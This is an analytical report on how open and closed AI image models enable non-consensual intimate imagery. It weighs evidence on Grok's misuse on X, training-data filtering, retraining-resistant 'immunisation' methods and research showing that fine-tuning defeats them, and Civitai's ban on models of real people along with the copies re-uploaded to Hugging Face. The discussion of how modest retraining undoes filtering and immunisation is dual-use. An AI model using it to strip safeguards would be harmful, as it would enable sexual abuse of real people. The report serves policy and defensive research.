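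In the earlier formula for harm, Grok seems to have raised the number of people who try more than any downloadable model could have so quickly, because X already had hundreds of millions of users, who could try it for free. Grok also increased the spread of each image by posting it publicly, whereas someone who runs an open model at home has to decide to publish the result, and many never do. However, Grok's account on X usually stopped short of nudity, and open models don't have to.

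Closed operators can also undo more of the damage. xAI had a record of who requested what, and X could suspend those users, delete the posts and turn the feature off. If a developer had released an equally capable editor with open weights on 29 December, it would probably have reached fewer people in the first fortnight, but nobody could have cut its use by 95 per cent over the next two weeks. A short surge from a closed service and years of steady use of an open model could cause similar amounts of harm.

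The overlap between the two groups of users is unclear. Most people who joined in on X had probably never considered installing a model, so their images are weak evidence of what users of open models would do without those models. But some open-model users were clearly interested in Grok, since it came up often on the forum that Medeiros and colleagues studied, even before the surge began.

X's restrictions also created a chance to see whether Grok users would switch to other tools. If they moved to nudification websites after 8 January, visits to those sites should have risen within days. ISD's traffic data cover December 2025 to March 2026, so a weekly breakdown might show whether this happened. A rise would suggest that at least some people used the sites as a substitute for Grok. If visits stayed flat, that would suggest many people stopped making these images once it became less convenient.

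### A range of baselines

The amount of NCII that people would make with only closed services depends on which of these operators is typical, and perhaps more on which is the most lenient. Someone whom one company refuses can try another. Suppose there were five services, each refusing 90 per cent of requests independently of the others. A person who tried all five would get at least one image with a probability of

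1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Refusals aren't independent, because a request that one company's filter catches is likely to trigger another's too, so the true figure would be lower. But a single operator that refuses almost nothing would make the other four's refusals nearly irrelevant if people had heard of it, as a great many had heard of Grok after the first week of January.

The earlier invented example had 4,300 images made with open models. Suppose that every maker would otherwise have turned to closed services. If there were only one such service, and it refused 90 per cent of requests, the uplift would be 3,870 images. If there were five such services, and users kept trying until one accepted or all had refused, the uplift would be about 2,540. If one lenient operator satisfied 80 per cent of users, it would be 860.

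An estimate against this baseline should therefore be given as a range, with its date and the assumed refusal rates. The uplift from the same open models would have been smaller in the first week of January 2026, when Grok was at its most permissive, than two weeks later.

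## Does changing the released model change its misuse?

X could restrict Grok after people had begun to misuse it, but the developer of an open-weight model has to act before release. It can filter the training data or alter the finished model to make it harder for others to train it to produce sexual content. Only some developers have filtered their data, so comparing what people built on successive models gives a rough test of whether such changes work.

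### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI trained the 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion, released between August and October 2022, on images from the web with little filtering. For version 2.0, released that November, it used an automatic filter to remove adult content from the training data. SDXL followed in July 2023, and its technical report doesn't describe how the company handled such content.

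Kamachee and colleagues counted how many Civitai models built on each generation had a sexual-content tag. They also searched the site's images for three sexual terms.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of sexual images | Little | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Sexual models | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models per non-sexual model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
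| Non-sexual models (calculated) | About 75,700 | About 930 | About 27,600 |
| Image search results | Over 179,000 | 128 | Over 300,000 |

The number of sexual models fell about 199-fold from 1.x to 2.x, which looks like a triumph for filtering. But the number of non-sexual models also collapsed. The ratio compares sexual models with non-sexual ones, so dividing the first count by the ratio gives the second, and the fall splits into two factors:

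fall in sexual models = fall in non-sexual models × fall in the ratio

199 ≈ 81 × 2.45

Most of the fall therefore came from people building very little of any kind on 2.x. Those who did build on it made sexual models less often, but only by a factor of about two and a half. The total number of models fell 101-fold, while the sexual share of that total (as opposed to the ratio) halved, from 33 to 17 per cent. If 2.x had been as popular as 1.x and kept its own ratio, Civitai would have had about 15,000 sexual models based on it. That would be 59 per cent fewer than for 1.x, but it would not have solved the problem.

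Image results fell even further than models, by a factor of at least 1,400. The true factor is probably larger, because one of the searches for 1.x reached the site's display limit of 100,000. The steeper fall in images suggests that people hardly used the few sexual models that existed for 2.x. But the fall in images can't be split in the same way without a matching count of non-sexual images.

### Why few people used version 2

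Filtering could itself have caused the 81-fold factor. Kamachee and colleagues quote a forum user who said people had abandoned 2.0 because it couldn't generate sexual content. If the hobbyists who wanted such content were also the ones who wrote guides and trained popular adapters, their absence would have made 2.x less attractive to everyone else.

The filter may also have made the model worse at ordinary pictures. A filter that is too strict can remove many harmless images of people from the training data, and a model that draws people badly will lose users who never wanted a nude. In that case, filtering reduced misuse only by making the model worse, and few developers would want to repeat that.

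Version 2.x also included changes unrelated to sexual content. It worked at a higher resolution and used a different text encoder, the component that turns the user's words into numbers the image model can use. Kamachee and colleagues quote another user who called 2.0 poor for celebrities and artists as well as for sexual content. The new encoder may explain part of that complaint, since it could have handled names differently.

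Adapters made for 1.x also didn't work with 2.x, so switching meant giving up a growing library. This can't be the whole explanation, because SDXL couldn't use the old adapters either and still attracted about 27,600 non-sexual models. But SDXL was a bigger improvement in quality, so people had more reason to switch.

The lower ratio for 2.x may partly reflect who chose to use it, since people who wanted sexual images could keep using 1.x. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that architecture and community preferences may have contributed, and they describe the pattern as an association.

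SDXL supports the case for filtering less than it seems to. Kamachee and colleagues say Stability AI appears to have resumed training on sexual content, but the company has not disclosed this, and their main evidence is that people used SDXL to make sexual images. It would be circular to use the same fact to show that unfiltered models attract more sexual use. Without SDXL, the comparison has one filtered model and one that its developer is known to have filtered very little.

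The counts also cover sexual models of every kind, including cartoon ones, so they don't measure NCII. They can't show that filtering 2.x prevented much harm overall, since anyone dissatisfied with it could keep using 1.x. They do suggest that a filtered release adds little to the supply of sexual models when an unfiltered one is freely available.

### The arrival of Flux

Flux appears to have increased the supply of person-specific models, even though several generations of Stable Diffusion were already in circulation when Black Forest Labs released it in August 2024. Hawkins and colleagues found a substantial jump that month in Civitai uploads tagged "celebrity". By December, these uploads had reached almost 2,400 a month, compared with an average of about 1,300 since the site opened.

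In August, Civitai had also banned paid requests for models of real people, which should have reduced uploads if it had any effect. The timing therefore suggests that Flux caused the increase, though a rise in the site's popularity could have contributed.

In the set that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 35 per cent of the Flux adapters on Civitai (1,085 of 3,072) were of real people, compared with 11 per cent of those for Stable Diffusion (799 of 7,119). The share for Flux rose steadily and reached 44.3 per cent in December. Users had downloaded the Flux adapters of real people about 722,000 times in under five months, and the Stable Diffusion ones in the set 759,000 times over a much longer period.

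The download comparison is probably biased in favor of Stable Diffusion's successor. The researchers found models by searching for the family's name in titles. Makers had less reason to include "Stable Diffusion" when nearly everything on the site was based on it, so the search may have missed a larger share of the older family's models. The full count includes 34,439 celebrity models, which suggests that the search missed many.

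Hawkins and colleagues attribute the jump to better picture quality and to an architecture that made adapters cheaper to train. They didn't test whether the new uploads added to the supply or replaced models that people would otherwise have made for Stable Diffusion. Total uploads rose, so Flux adapters can't have replaced Stable Diffusion adapters one for one. But some of the increase may be duplicates, because a hobbyist who switches to Flux has to remake the whole collection, and a second adapter of the same actress raises the count without adding a new target.

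Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,400 of the adapters uploaded in December were for Flux, and that makers would have uploaded 600 of them for Stable Diffusion if Flux hadn't existed. If 500 of the other 800 showed women who already had an adapter, the release added 800 adapters that month but at most 300 newly depicted people. The 500 remakes could still do harm, because a more convincing likeness may lead people to make more images or to believe the ones they see.

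Researchers could check this with records that Civitai already had. They would need each adapter's upload date, base model and the name of the person it depicts, and could then count how many names first appeared after August 2024. They could also see whether the makers were newcomers or had previously worked with Stable Diffusion.

It is unclear whether the jump meant more sexual images. Judging by their names, 130 of the 1,271 Flux models of real people (10 per cent) were also sexual, compared with 127 of the 810 for Stable Diffusion (16 per cent), but makers of both had reason to hide a sexual purpose. Flux clearly increased the supply of tools for depicting real people, but the increase in NCII could have been large or small.

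### Filtering tested under controlled conditions

Version 2.x differed from 1.x in several ways at once. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* by training image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data, keeping everything else constant. They examined a proposal to remove all pictures of children from training data so that a model couldn't combine them with adult sexual content. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested it with a harmless stand-in, pictures of children wearing glasses.

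The first difficulty was the filter. The best of more than 20 automatic methods found about 94 per cent of the pictures of children in one dataset, but also wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the pictures without children. At that detection rate, a collection of billions would still contain millions of pictures of children. A nudity filter might do better or worse, but Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out pictures of children partly because sexual content is harder to define.

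Filtering made the stand-in only slightly harder to produce. The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts to reach a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, so more than a fifth of attempts succeeded. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a summary from the lead researcher's institute, puts the added effort at up to about ten attempts. The operator of a closed service might notice someone trying that often and suspend the account, but no operator monitors a model that someone runs at home.

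People with the weights could also undo the filtering with a modest amount of further training, after which the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones. Filtering had no detectable effect on personalisation (teaching a model one individual's face), which is the step that matters most for person-specific models. That test used only three people and a handful of raters, so it could have missed a small effect.

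These failures might have happened because the filters missed some images, so Creţu and colleagues also tried to simulate a perfect filter. They took a cartoon character that first appeared after Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the training data couldn't have contained it. No description they tried made the model draw it. After further training, the model drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures. Learning a cartoon character is different from learning realistic nudity, but the result makes it hard to argue that a better filter alone would protect an open model.

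Filtering also had side effects. One of the filtered models was worse at drawing playgrounds and drew mothers as older women. This supports the suspicion that removing sexual images could have damaged ordinary pictures of people in Stable Diffusion 2.x, although Creţu and colleagues didn't test that. An earlier research team removed all people from its training data, and its model could no longer draw anybody. That would stop direct requests for NCII, but it would also prevent most of what people want from an image generator.

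Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children out of the training data gives open models no protection, yet people made almost no sexual models for Stable Diffusion 2.x, judging by counts on Civitai. These findings are compatible because the experiment measured what a determined person could do, not how many people would bother when an easier model was available. A hobbyist could have taught 2.x to produce nudity, but had little reason to while 1.x already produced it.

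If every open model had filtered training data, people would again have a reason to retrain one. One skilled person could do this and share the result for everyone else to download. The counts for 2.x therefore probably overstate what filtering would achieve if all developers did it.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that extra effort deters many people, and compare NCII with digital piracy. They cite research in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, even though determined users could still find it. Many people who make NCII are teenagers with little skill who might be easy to discourage, but they mostly use packaged services, and the operator of a service has to retrain a model only once for all its customers. Filtering would therefore deter casual users who run models at home much more than it would deter businesses.

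### Models that resist retraining

Developers can also try to make a finished model "unlearn" a capability. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a small number of examples can reverse many unlearning methods, and they call the techniques for protecting open-weight models "immature". They think filtering the training data may be more robust, though it seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping with weapons, than against simple ones. Producing nudity is probably closer to a simple ability.

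A newer approach, immunisation, tries to make the model a bad starting point for learning the unwanted material again. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, alternate between two kinds of training. One keeps the model good at harmless pictures. The other damages its handling of the unwanted concept by minimising

immunisation loss = −(error on unwanted images) + β × (distance of internal signals from random noise)

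The minus sign means the training rewards mistakes on the unwanted images. That alone could leave useful, recoverable information in the model's inner layers, so the other term pushes the signals in those layers towards noise. The number β sets the balance between the two terms.

Abdalla and colleagues applied GIFT, an immunisation method, to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then tried to teach the model explicit content again. A model protected by an older erasure method relearned it quickly. Another immunisation method, IMMA, prevented relearning but also damaged the model's ability to learn harmless subjects. The GIFT model could learn harmless subjects, and it still produced noise or failed pictures after 2,500 steps of training on explicit content, the longest test.

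This is the best result so far for a model that resists sexual retraining and remains useful. However, the tests were small. The images used to protect and to attack the model came from the same set of 40, and the method dealt with one concept at a time. Protection against an artist's style weakened after about 600 steps, when the model began to copy its training pictures. Abdalla and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee immunity and that more sophisticated techniques might defeat it.

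Later work gives reason to take that warning seriously. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested four other immunisation methods, including IMMA. A developer who immunises a model has to guess how people will later retrain it. The researchers changed one part of the retraining at a time, such as the data, so that it no longer matched the guess. Protection weakened substantially, and in many cases the model relearned the unwanted ability nearly as well as an unprotected one.

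Li and colleagues didn't test GIFT, and their image generators had to relearn painting styles rather than sexual content. GIFT also doesn't depend on a guess about the training method, and it held up against two methods. But the images used to protect the model and those used to attack it came from the same collection, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. Someone could rerun the GIFT tests with images from another source to check this.

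Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, found a more general obstacle. They explain many defences of this kind as ways of slowing down later training. A model learns by taking small steps that reduce its error, and the largest safe step is roughly

step size = 1 ÷ L

where L measures how sharply the slope of the error can change. A developer can rearrange the weights so that L becomes enormous while the model's outputs stay the same. Safe steps then become so small that training gets nowhere.

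But Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker who understands the defence can restore normal training speed, with an amount of work that grows only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of methods, including their own. They conclude that a lasting defence would have to do something other than slow down learning. In their tests on language models, most existing defences failed quickly, including the noise method that inspired part of GIFT.

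They distinguish between preventing accidental misuse, where slowing training may be worthwhile, and stopping motivated attackers. NCII falls between the two. Most people who train an adapter follow a guide and use standard software, so a defence that makes that software fail could stop many of them, but it would no longer work for any of them once somebody published a repaired copy of the model.

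A model protected against producing sexual content can still learn faces. Someone could use it to make a clothed picture of a colleague and then use another tool to make the picture sexual, so the protection would prevent few images unless most models in circulation had it.

### What developers disclose

Testing any of this on real releases requires knowing what each developer did. Kamachee and colleagues looked for this information in the technical reports and licences of the ten open video models whose market shares they had compared. They also wrote to all ten developers, but only the developer of CogVideoX replied, and its reply was brief.

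| Safeguard | Developers that mentioned it | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual training data | 2 of 10 | One sentence in Wan's report; CogVideoX by email |
| Unlearning or resistance to retraining | 0 of 10 | |
| Testing for sexual capabilities | 2 of 10 | Cosmos in its report; CogVideoX by email |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 | |
| Ban on NCII in the licence | 5 of 10 | Between one sentence and two sections |

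Three of the developers mentioned none of these safeguards. No developer reported testing how its model behaved after fine-tuning, although many people use fine-tuned versions. The most common measure was a licence term, which is hard to enforce. Some developers may have done more than they reported. Kamachee and colleagues also searched only in English, although several of the companies are based outside English-speaking countries.

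A developer's statement that it filtered its training data isn't enough to show whether the filtering worked. Alibaba says it scored all the training data for its Wan model for sexual content and filtered out inappropriate material. Yet Wan was the leading open model for sexual videos, both on Civitai and on the message board that Cui and colleagues studied. The filter may have been weak, or fine-tuning may have undone a strong one. Outsiders can't tell which, because Alibaba didn't publish the threshold it used or how much material it removed.

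Koltermann reports a similar complaint from Creţu, who says many companies publicly support child safety recommendations without revealing which measures they have adopted or how well those measures work. Developers would need few resources, compared with training the model, to publish the filter's error rates and the results of a retraining test. Researchers could then compare two releases with known safeguards instead of guessing what the safeguards were from how people misused the models.

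## What happened when hosting sites changed their rules

Hosting sites can restrict a model even after its developer has lost control of the copies. In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, which closed the largest known public collection of them. The ban is the closest thing to an experiment on the supply of person-specific models, but several other things changed in the same few months.

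### The rules before 2025

Civitai used to allow models of real people, though it prohibited sexual images of them. It couldn't see what users did with those models on their own computers.

Civitai had more control over its own image generator, which users could run without downloading anything. It blocked requests that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms, according to *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, by the technology news site 404 Media. But a filter for celebrities' names would do little to protect anyone else. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes at least one paid request for a model of a private person with no significant online presence.

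Hugging Face put more emphasis on consent. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) calls consent a core value, and the site's rules prohibit sexual content created without it. But the company encouraged users to settle disputes among themselves, "intervening only when necessary". In practice it acted mainly on reports, and a woman can't report a model of herself if she doesn't know it exists.

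Neither site prohibited models simply for depicting real people. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* explains that rules for models are hard to write because an AI system can contain content, as a picture does, but is also an open-ended tool. An adapter trained on portraits contains nothing sexual, so a moderator applying a rule against sexual content has to guess how people will use the file. If a site bans every model of a real person, the moderator only has to determine whom a model depicts, but the ban also removes harmless models, including those people might use for fan art or political satire.

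### Payment companies and the ban at Civitai

On 23 April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content, such as depictions of incest and self-harm. It still allowed models of real people, but made them harder to find and stopped people from earning money from them, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported.

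This compromise lasted a month. Civitai announced in its *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, that it was removing all models and images of real people, whether famous or not and whether sexual or innocuous. The ban covered even fan art of Indiana Jones if it showed Harrison Ford. Uploaders could still access their own files for a short time before Civitai removed them.

The company said it needed the ban to continue talks with specialist payment partners and had to complete it that week. It had lost its card processor around this time, which made it harder to refuse a new partner's conditions. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed that week. The payment talks probably affected the timing more, since the US law punishes people who publish NCII, not those who share a model that could produce it. Transformer's July 2025 article *Why is Hugging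 Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* notes that neither the US nor the UK had explicitly banned distributing such tools.

Payment companies also pushed at least one other host to restrict content. Tensor.Art, a site for making images and sharing models, "temporarily" restricted pornographic content and depictions of real celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment companies probably have less leverage over Hugging Face, which has investors such as Google and Amazon and doesn't depend on adult content for its income.

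Civitai said the ban might not be permanent. It was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which could allow some models of real people to return.

### The copies on Hugging Face

Civitai's users began organising an archive earlier in May, when the company indicated that more changes were coming. The delay before removal gave them extra time. Hundreds of people joined a chat group to find and copy the models, and some shared software that uploaded them to Hugging Face in batches. By July, over 5,000 of the models were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

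The copies had generic names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name wouldn't find them. Users had to go through a separate website that matched each file to its old name. 404 Media traced the copies using Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models, which included a hash for each file. Since an exact copy has the same hash as the original, Hugging Face could presumably have used the list to find the copies itself. This method would miss altered files, but it wouldn't require anyone to work out whom "Test model" depicts.

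It is tempting to divide the 5,000 copies by the roughly 35,000 models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted:

5,000 ÷ 34,439 ≈ 15%, or about a seventh

This share isn't a survival rate, because its denominator of 34,439 is a count from December 2024. Civitai later deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media. The two totals are fairly consistent, since makers were adding almost 2,400 celebrity models a month at the end of 2024, and five more months at that rate would bring the total to about 46,000. With 50,000 as the denominator, the share falls to 10 per cent.

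The numerator of 5,000 is also incomplete. Volunteers were still uploading models when the article appeared, and the count excludes copies on other sites, in private chats and on the computers of people who had downloaded them before the ban. If volunteers saved the most popular models first, a tenth of the files could account for far more than a tenth of the use.

Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions about how it would moderate the copies, and the copies were still up more than a week after that article. The company's head of communications then told Transformer that staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked for specific links. She didn't say whether the company was looking for the copies itself. Transformer sent its list, and by 24 July Hugging Face had removed some but not all of the models. It hadn't banned the few users who appeared to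 have uploaded much of the collection.

Later accounts make the delay sound longer than the evidence supports. Kamachee and colleagues write that some models stayed up for nearly five months despite multiple requests. But Transformer reported that figure for a single model, and sent Hugging Face the link only shortly before publication. That model must also have gone online in about February or March, before Civitai's ban, so its age doesn't show how long the re-uploaded copies survived.

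The better evidence of weak enforcement comes from a year later. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that most uploaders from the earlier investigation still had accounts, though some or all of their content was gone. Another user was hosting more than a dozen adapters explicitly meant for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. These clearly broke the existing rule on consent, so Hugging Face could have deleted them without a new policy. The company had not replied by the time the article was published.

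### Activity after the ban

Any change in use after May 2025 could have several causes besides Civitai's ban.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 April | Civitai hides and demonetises models of real people |
| 5 May | MrDeepFakes closes |
| 22 May | Civitai announces the ban, in the week that the TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law |
| June | Black Forest Labs describes an open model that edits a single photo without an adapter |
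| July | 404 Media reports the copies on Hugging Face |
| 31 July | Stability AI's new terms prohibit sexually explicit content |

In response to Stability AI's new terms, Civitai also announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that its own generator would no longer offer Stability AI's core models from 30 July. A fall in sexual images on the site after that date could therefore be unrelated to the ban on depicting real people.

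Wang and colleagues found that harmful models suddenly moved in large numbers from Civitai to a less moderated archive site right after the April rules. They suggest that the rules influenced where makers put their models, but report only that the two events coincided. Most of the models that moved probably weren't made to depict real people, because only about 4 per cent of the harmful models in their data were for real-person likenesses, and the April rules banned several other kinds of content outright.

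The archive also had the highest average number of downloads per harmful model of the sites studied. This would be good evidence of displacement if the downloads happened on the archive after the models moved. But if the archive copied Civitai's old download counts along with the files, some of those downloads happened before the ban.

On the anonymous forum that Medeiros and colleagues studied, mentions of adapters, models and file-sharing links rose briefly in July and August 2025. The researchers think users may have moved there from Civitai. The data don't show whether the forum was already busier by June than in April, because they begin in June, after the ban. The two-month delay between the ban and the rise also weakens this explanation. Users may have needed time to notice what they had lost, but the July press coverage and Stability AI's new terms fit the timing at least as well.

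One exchange from September suggests that some people found adapters harder to get. A user asked where to find more than the thread's opening post listed. Another replied that a well-regarded maker shared files only over a peer-to-peer network "because he is American", and pointed to a website with more. From this second-hand account, the maker seems to have been worried about the law. The first user still got an answer just by asking on the right forum.

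By early 2026, an archive had become the main source of models for the message board that Cui and colleagues studied. The archive, which preserves models removed elsewhere, held 98.7 per cent of the sexual models that users linked to. Almost all of these had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face. The original hosts had deleted 63.0 per cent of them at least once, but they could still be downloaded through other links.

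The 63 per cent isn't the rate at which deletion fails, because people rarely link to a model that nobody can download any more. If a host had deleted 10,000 models and 9,000 had vanished completely, the researchers would have seen only some of the other 1,000. The figure shows that deletion had done little to stop this community from getting the models it still wanted. Cui and colleagues conclude that hosts should concentrate on preventing harmful models from being published, since removing them later is difficult in practice.

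The dependence on a single archive could also be a weakness. An archive that doesn't store the files itself needs working links to copies on other sites. In the cases that 404 Media traced, the copies were on Hugging Face, which could break many links at once by checking uploads against a list of deleted models. The archivists could then move the files again, but they would need another large site that would store them for free.

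In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues found over 29,000 models with suggestive terms across Civitai and Hugging Face, but this count is little evidence of what the ban did. They have no matching count from before May 2025, and their search terms didn't include people's names. They also limited the Civitai results to models that generate sexual content, but counted any image or video generator on Hugging Face. Many of the Civitai results may be general sexual models, which the ban on real people didn't cover.

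None of these studies measured whether people made fewer sexual images of real people after the ban. They also didn't compare downloads of person-specific models, new uploads or the prices of custom adapters before and after it. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted in May 2025 that the ban would significantly hamper the making of such images, "at least temporarily". The forecast was reasonable, but nobody has tested it.

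### Official pressure on Hugging Face

Hugging Face came under much more official pressure after AI Forensics published its audit of the site's free demos on 28 July 2026. Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for childhood, referred the company to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content online (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The Commission said it was examining the findings (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

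On 30 July, US Senator Margaret Hassan (2026), the ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. She asked what checks demos went through before becoming public, how many demos the company had found that could make NCII, how many it had removed, and how people depicted in such images could notify the company. She requested answers by 20 August. The answers would be useful even without a new law, because outsiders can't count removals reliably.

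The letter cites a WIRED report in which Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted. The company also said it couldn't technically filter requests or scan outputs across the whole site. The prototype AI Forensics built in August weakens this defence but doesn't fully refute it, because testing each demo is a much smaller job than checking every request to it. Hugging Face could test the most popular demos first.

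Much of this pressure concerns the demos. The adapters from Civitai are a separate problem, because filtering every demo would not remove them and the demos can digitally undress anyone without them.

New laws may not clearly cover hosts either. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the EU's new ban on nudification systems targets the companies that develop them and the people who use them. It is less certain how far the ban applies to a site that stores someone else's adapter. Britain has passed a law against distributing nudification tools, but the government had not yet brought it into force in June 2026, according to Transformer.

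Civitai banned all models of real people, but Hugging Face does not appear to have done the same. Hugging Face's enforcement of its other rules was still uneven in November. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the site had taken down one model advertised for cyberattacks but left up others with similar descriptions.

### Extra effort or new addresses

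People who think removal only moves the files elsewhere can point to the 5,000 copies and the archive. A hobbyist who knew the right chat group may have lost very little access, and the operator of a nudification service may have lost none.

Civitai also let users train adapters and generate images on its site, so they didn't need a good graphics card. Kamachee and colleagues cite the company's figure of 446,000 adapters trained with the site in 2024, across all subjects. If Civitai enforced the ban on these tools as well as on its public pages, casual users lost the easiest way to use adapters of real people. Re-uploading the files to an archive didn't restore it, because an archive doesn't provide the computers to run them.

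Both accounts can be right, depending on what one counts. Take an invented group of 1,000 people who used these adapters for NCII. Suppose 900 were casual users who would have made five images each, and 100 were hobbyists who would have made 200 each. If 60 per cent of the casual users gave up after the ban and all the hobbyists carried on:

fall in users = 540 ÷ 1,000 = 54%

fall in images = 2,700 ÷ 24,500 ≈ 11%

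More than half of the users would have stopped, but the number of images would hardly have changed. A forum of mostly hobbyists would show almost no effect, which is one reason not to judge the ban by the forums.

The ban's effect on new adapters may matter more in the long run than what happens to the old ones. Adapters don't carry over to newer base models, so an archive from May 2025 gradually becomes outdated, and anyone who trains a replacement needs somewhere to share it. If makers now share adapters mostly in private groups instead of on Civitai, fewer people will come across them. One test would be to count the new person-specific adapters on the archive and Hugging Face for base models released since the ban.

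The gain from the ban is probably smaller than it would have been two years earlier. Open editors that need only one photo began to replace adapters within weeks of the ban, and private individuals seldom had public adapters made of them anyway.

Researchers could still use the incomplete archive to study whether removing the models prevented some images. By July 2025, volunteers had copied only some of the deleted models to Hugging Face. For each person on the list of deleted models, researchers could record how often new sexual images appeared on public forums before and after May. They could then compare people whose adapters had been copied with people whose adapters had similar download counts but had not been. If images declined equally for both groups, the loss of the adapter probably wasn't the reason. A steeper decline for people whose adapters hadn't reappeared would suggest that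 removal prevented some images. Volunteers may have saved the adapters they expected to be most popular, so matching on past downloads wouldn't remove all the bias.

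## What the evidence implies for decisions on open release

The developer makes the first decision, because a hosting site can delete a model only after somebody has published it. The developer can withhold the weights, or it can publish them with safeguards, such as filtering the training data, building in resistance to retraining, releasing the model in stages or attaching a licence. Hosting sites and services then decide what to offer. No study has measured how much NCII any of these options prevents, but the evidence is better for some than for others.

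| Option | Main evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the weights | DALL-E 2 and Grok; the jump in celebrity adapters after Flux's release | Strong that the developer keeps control; weak on how much NCII this prevents while other open models exist |
| Filter the training data | Models built on successive versions of Stable Diffusion; one controlled experiment | Moderate that it puts off casual users; good that retraining undoes it |
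| Add safeguards that resist retraining | Small laboratory tests | Weak; later tests got past several similar methods |
| Release in stages | No comparison of misuse before and after | Very weak |
| Restrict by licence | Stable Diffusion's terms; five open video models whose licences ban NCII | Good that a licence alone doesn't stop individuals; some sign that companies comply |
| Act at hosting sites | Civitai's ban and the copies that followed | Good that copies survive; very weak on whether people make fewer images |
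| Act at services | X's restrictions on Grok | Good for a service under public pressure; weak for nudification companies |

Withholding the model is the only option here that keeps a skilled user from modifying their own copy. It also gives up every benefit of open release, and may prevent very little if people can switch to a similar open model. Filtering gives up much less, so a developer that has decided to publish has good reason to filter, provided the model can still draw people properly. The developer shouldn't present filtering as proof that the model is safe.

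A developer could release a model in stages by first offering it on its own servers, as a beta test or as a service that lets customers fine-tune it. Kamachee and colleagues suggest that this would let the developer spot misuse and fix the model before publishing the weights. However, people who want to make NCII have good reason to wait for the open weights, which they can use without being monitored. Many abusive requests during the trial would therefore be a clear warning, but few would be weak evidence that the open release will go well. Stability AI held a beta test before it released Stable Diffusion, but reportedly did not have testers look for this kind of misuse. Kamachee and colleagues also note that staged release may be harder for academics and small developers than for large companies.

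Licences probably work better on companies than on individuals. Someone running a model at home can ignore the terms, but Civitai stopped offering Stability AI's core models in its own generator when Stability AI prohibited explicit content.

### Who should be responsible

Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers foreseeably contribute to avoidable harm if they train a realistic video model without effective filtering, add too few safeguards afterwards, and then publish the weights. They say hosting sites amplify the harm if they don't actively look for models made for NCII. But they don't want to prohibit open models, which they consider valuable for safety research and for preventing power from being concentrated. They also think that powerful open models are probably inevitable, and that developers and hosts can reduce the harm substantially without a ban.

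There is strong evidence that this harm is foreseeable. By 2025, any developer of a video model could see what people had done with Stable Diffusion. It is less clear how much of the harm is avoidable, because people can use a modest amount of retraining to restore what a developer has filtered out. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge this, so their argument depends on how many people the extra work would deter.

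Kapoor and colleagues focus more on what happens after release. In 2024 they judged that nobody could generally stop the spread of image models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, but that it was feasible and justified to crack down on models tailored for NCII and on the distribution of the images. Targeting tailored models made sense when users needed a separate adapter for each person. It works less well now that a general image editor can produce a nude image of anyone from a single photo.

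They also say that developers and users of open models lack established norms for dividing responsibility for safety. They ask developers to state which safeguards they have built in and which they expect others to add, so that a company building an app doesn't assume the developer has already dealt with the problem. Many hosts and open-source advocates hold a similar view, that responsibility is shared. Staff of Hugging Face, GitHub, Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative, which have an interest in openness, helped write the paper. Stella Biderman of the open-model group EleutherAI co-wrote both this paper and the one by Kamachee and colleagues, so the two positions may be closer than they first appear.

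Shared responsibility can also mean that no one acts. The developer can point to its licence, the hosting site can wait for a report, and the person in the image may never learn which model to report. It would be more useful to ask each company to act on what it controls. The developer controls the training data, the host can test the demos on its servers, and a packaged service can check every photo it receives.

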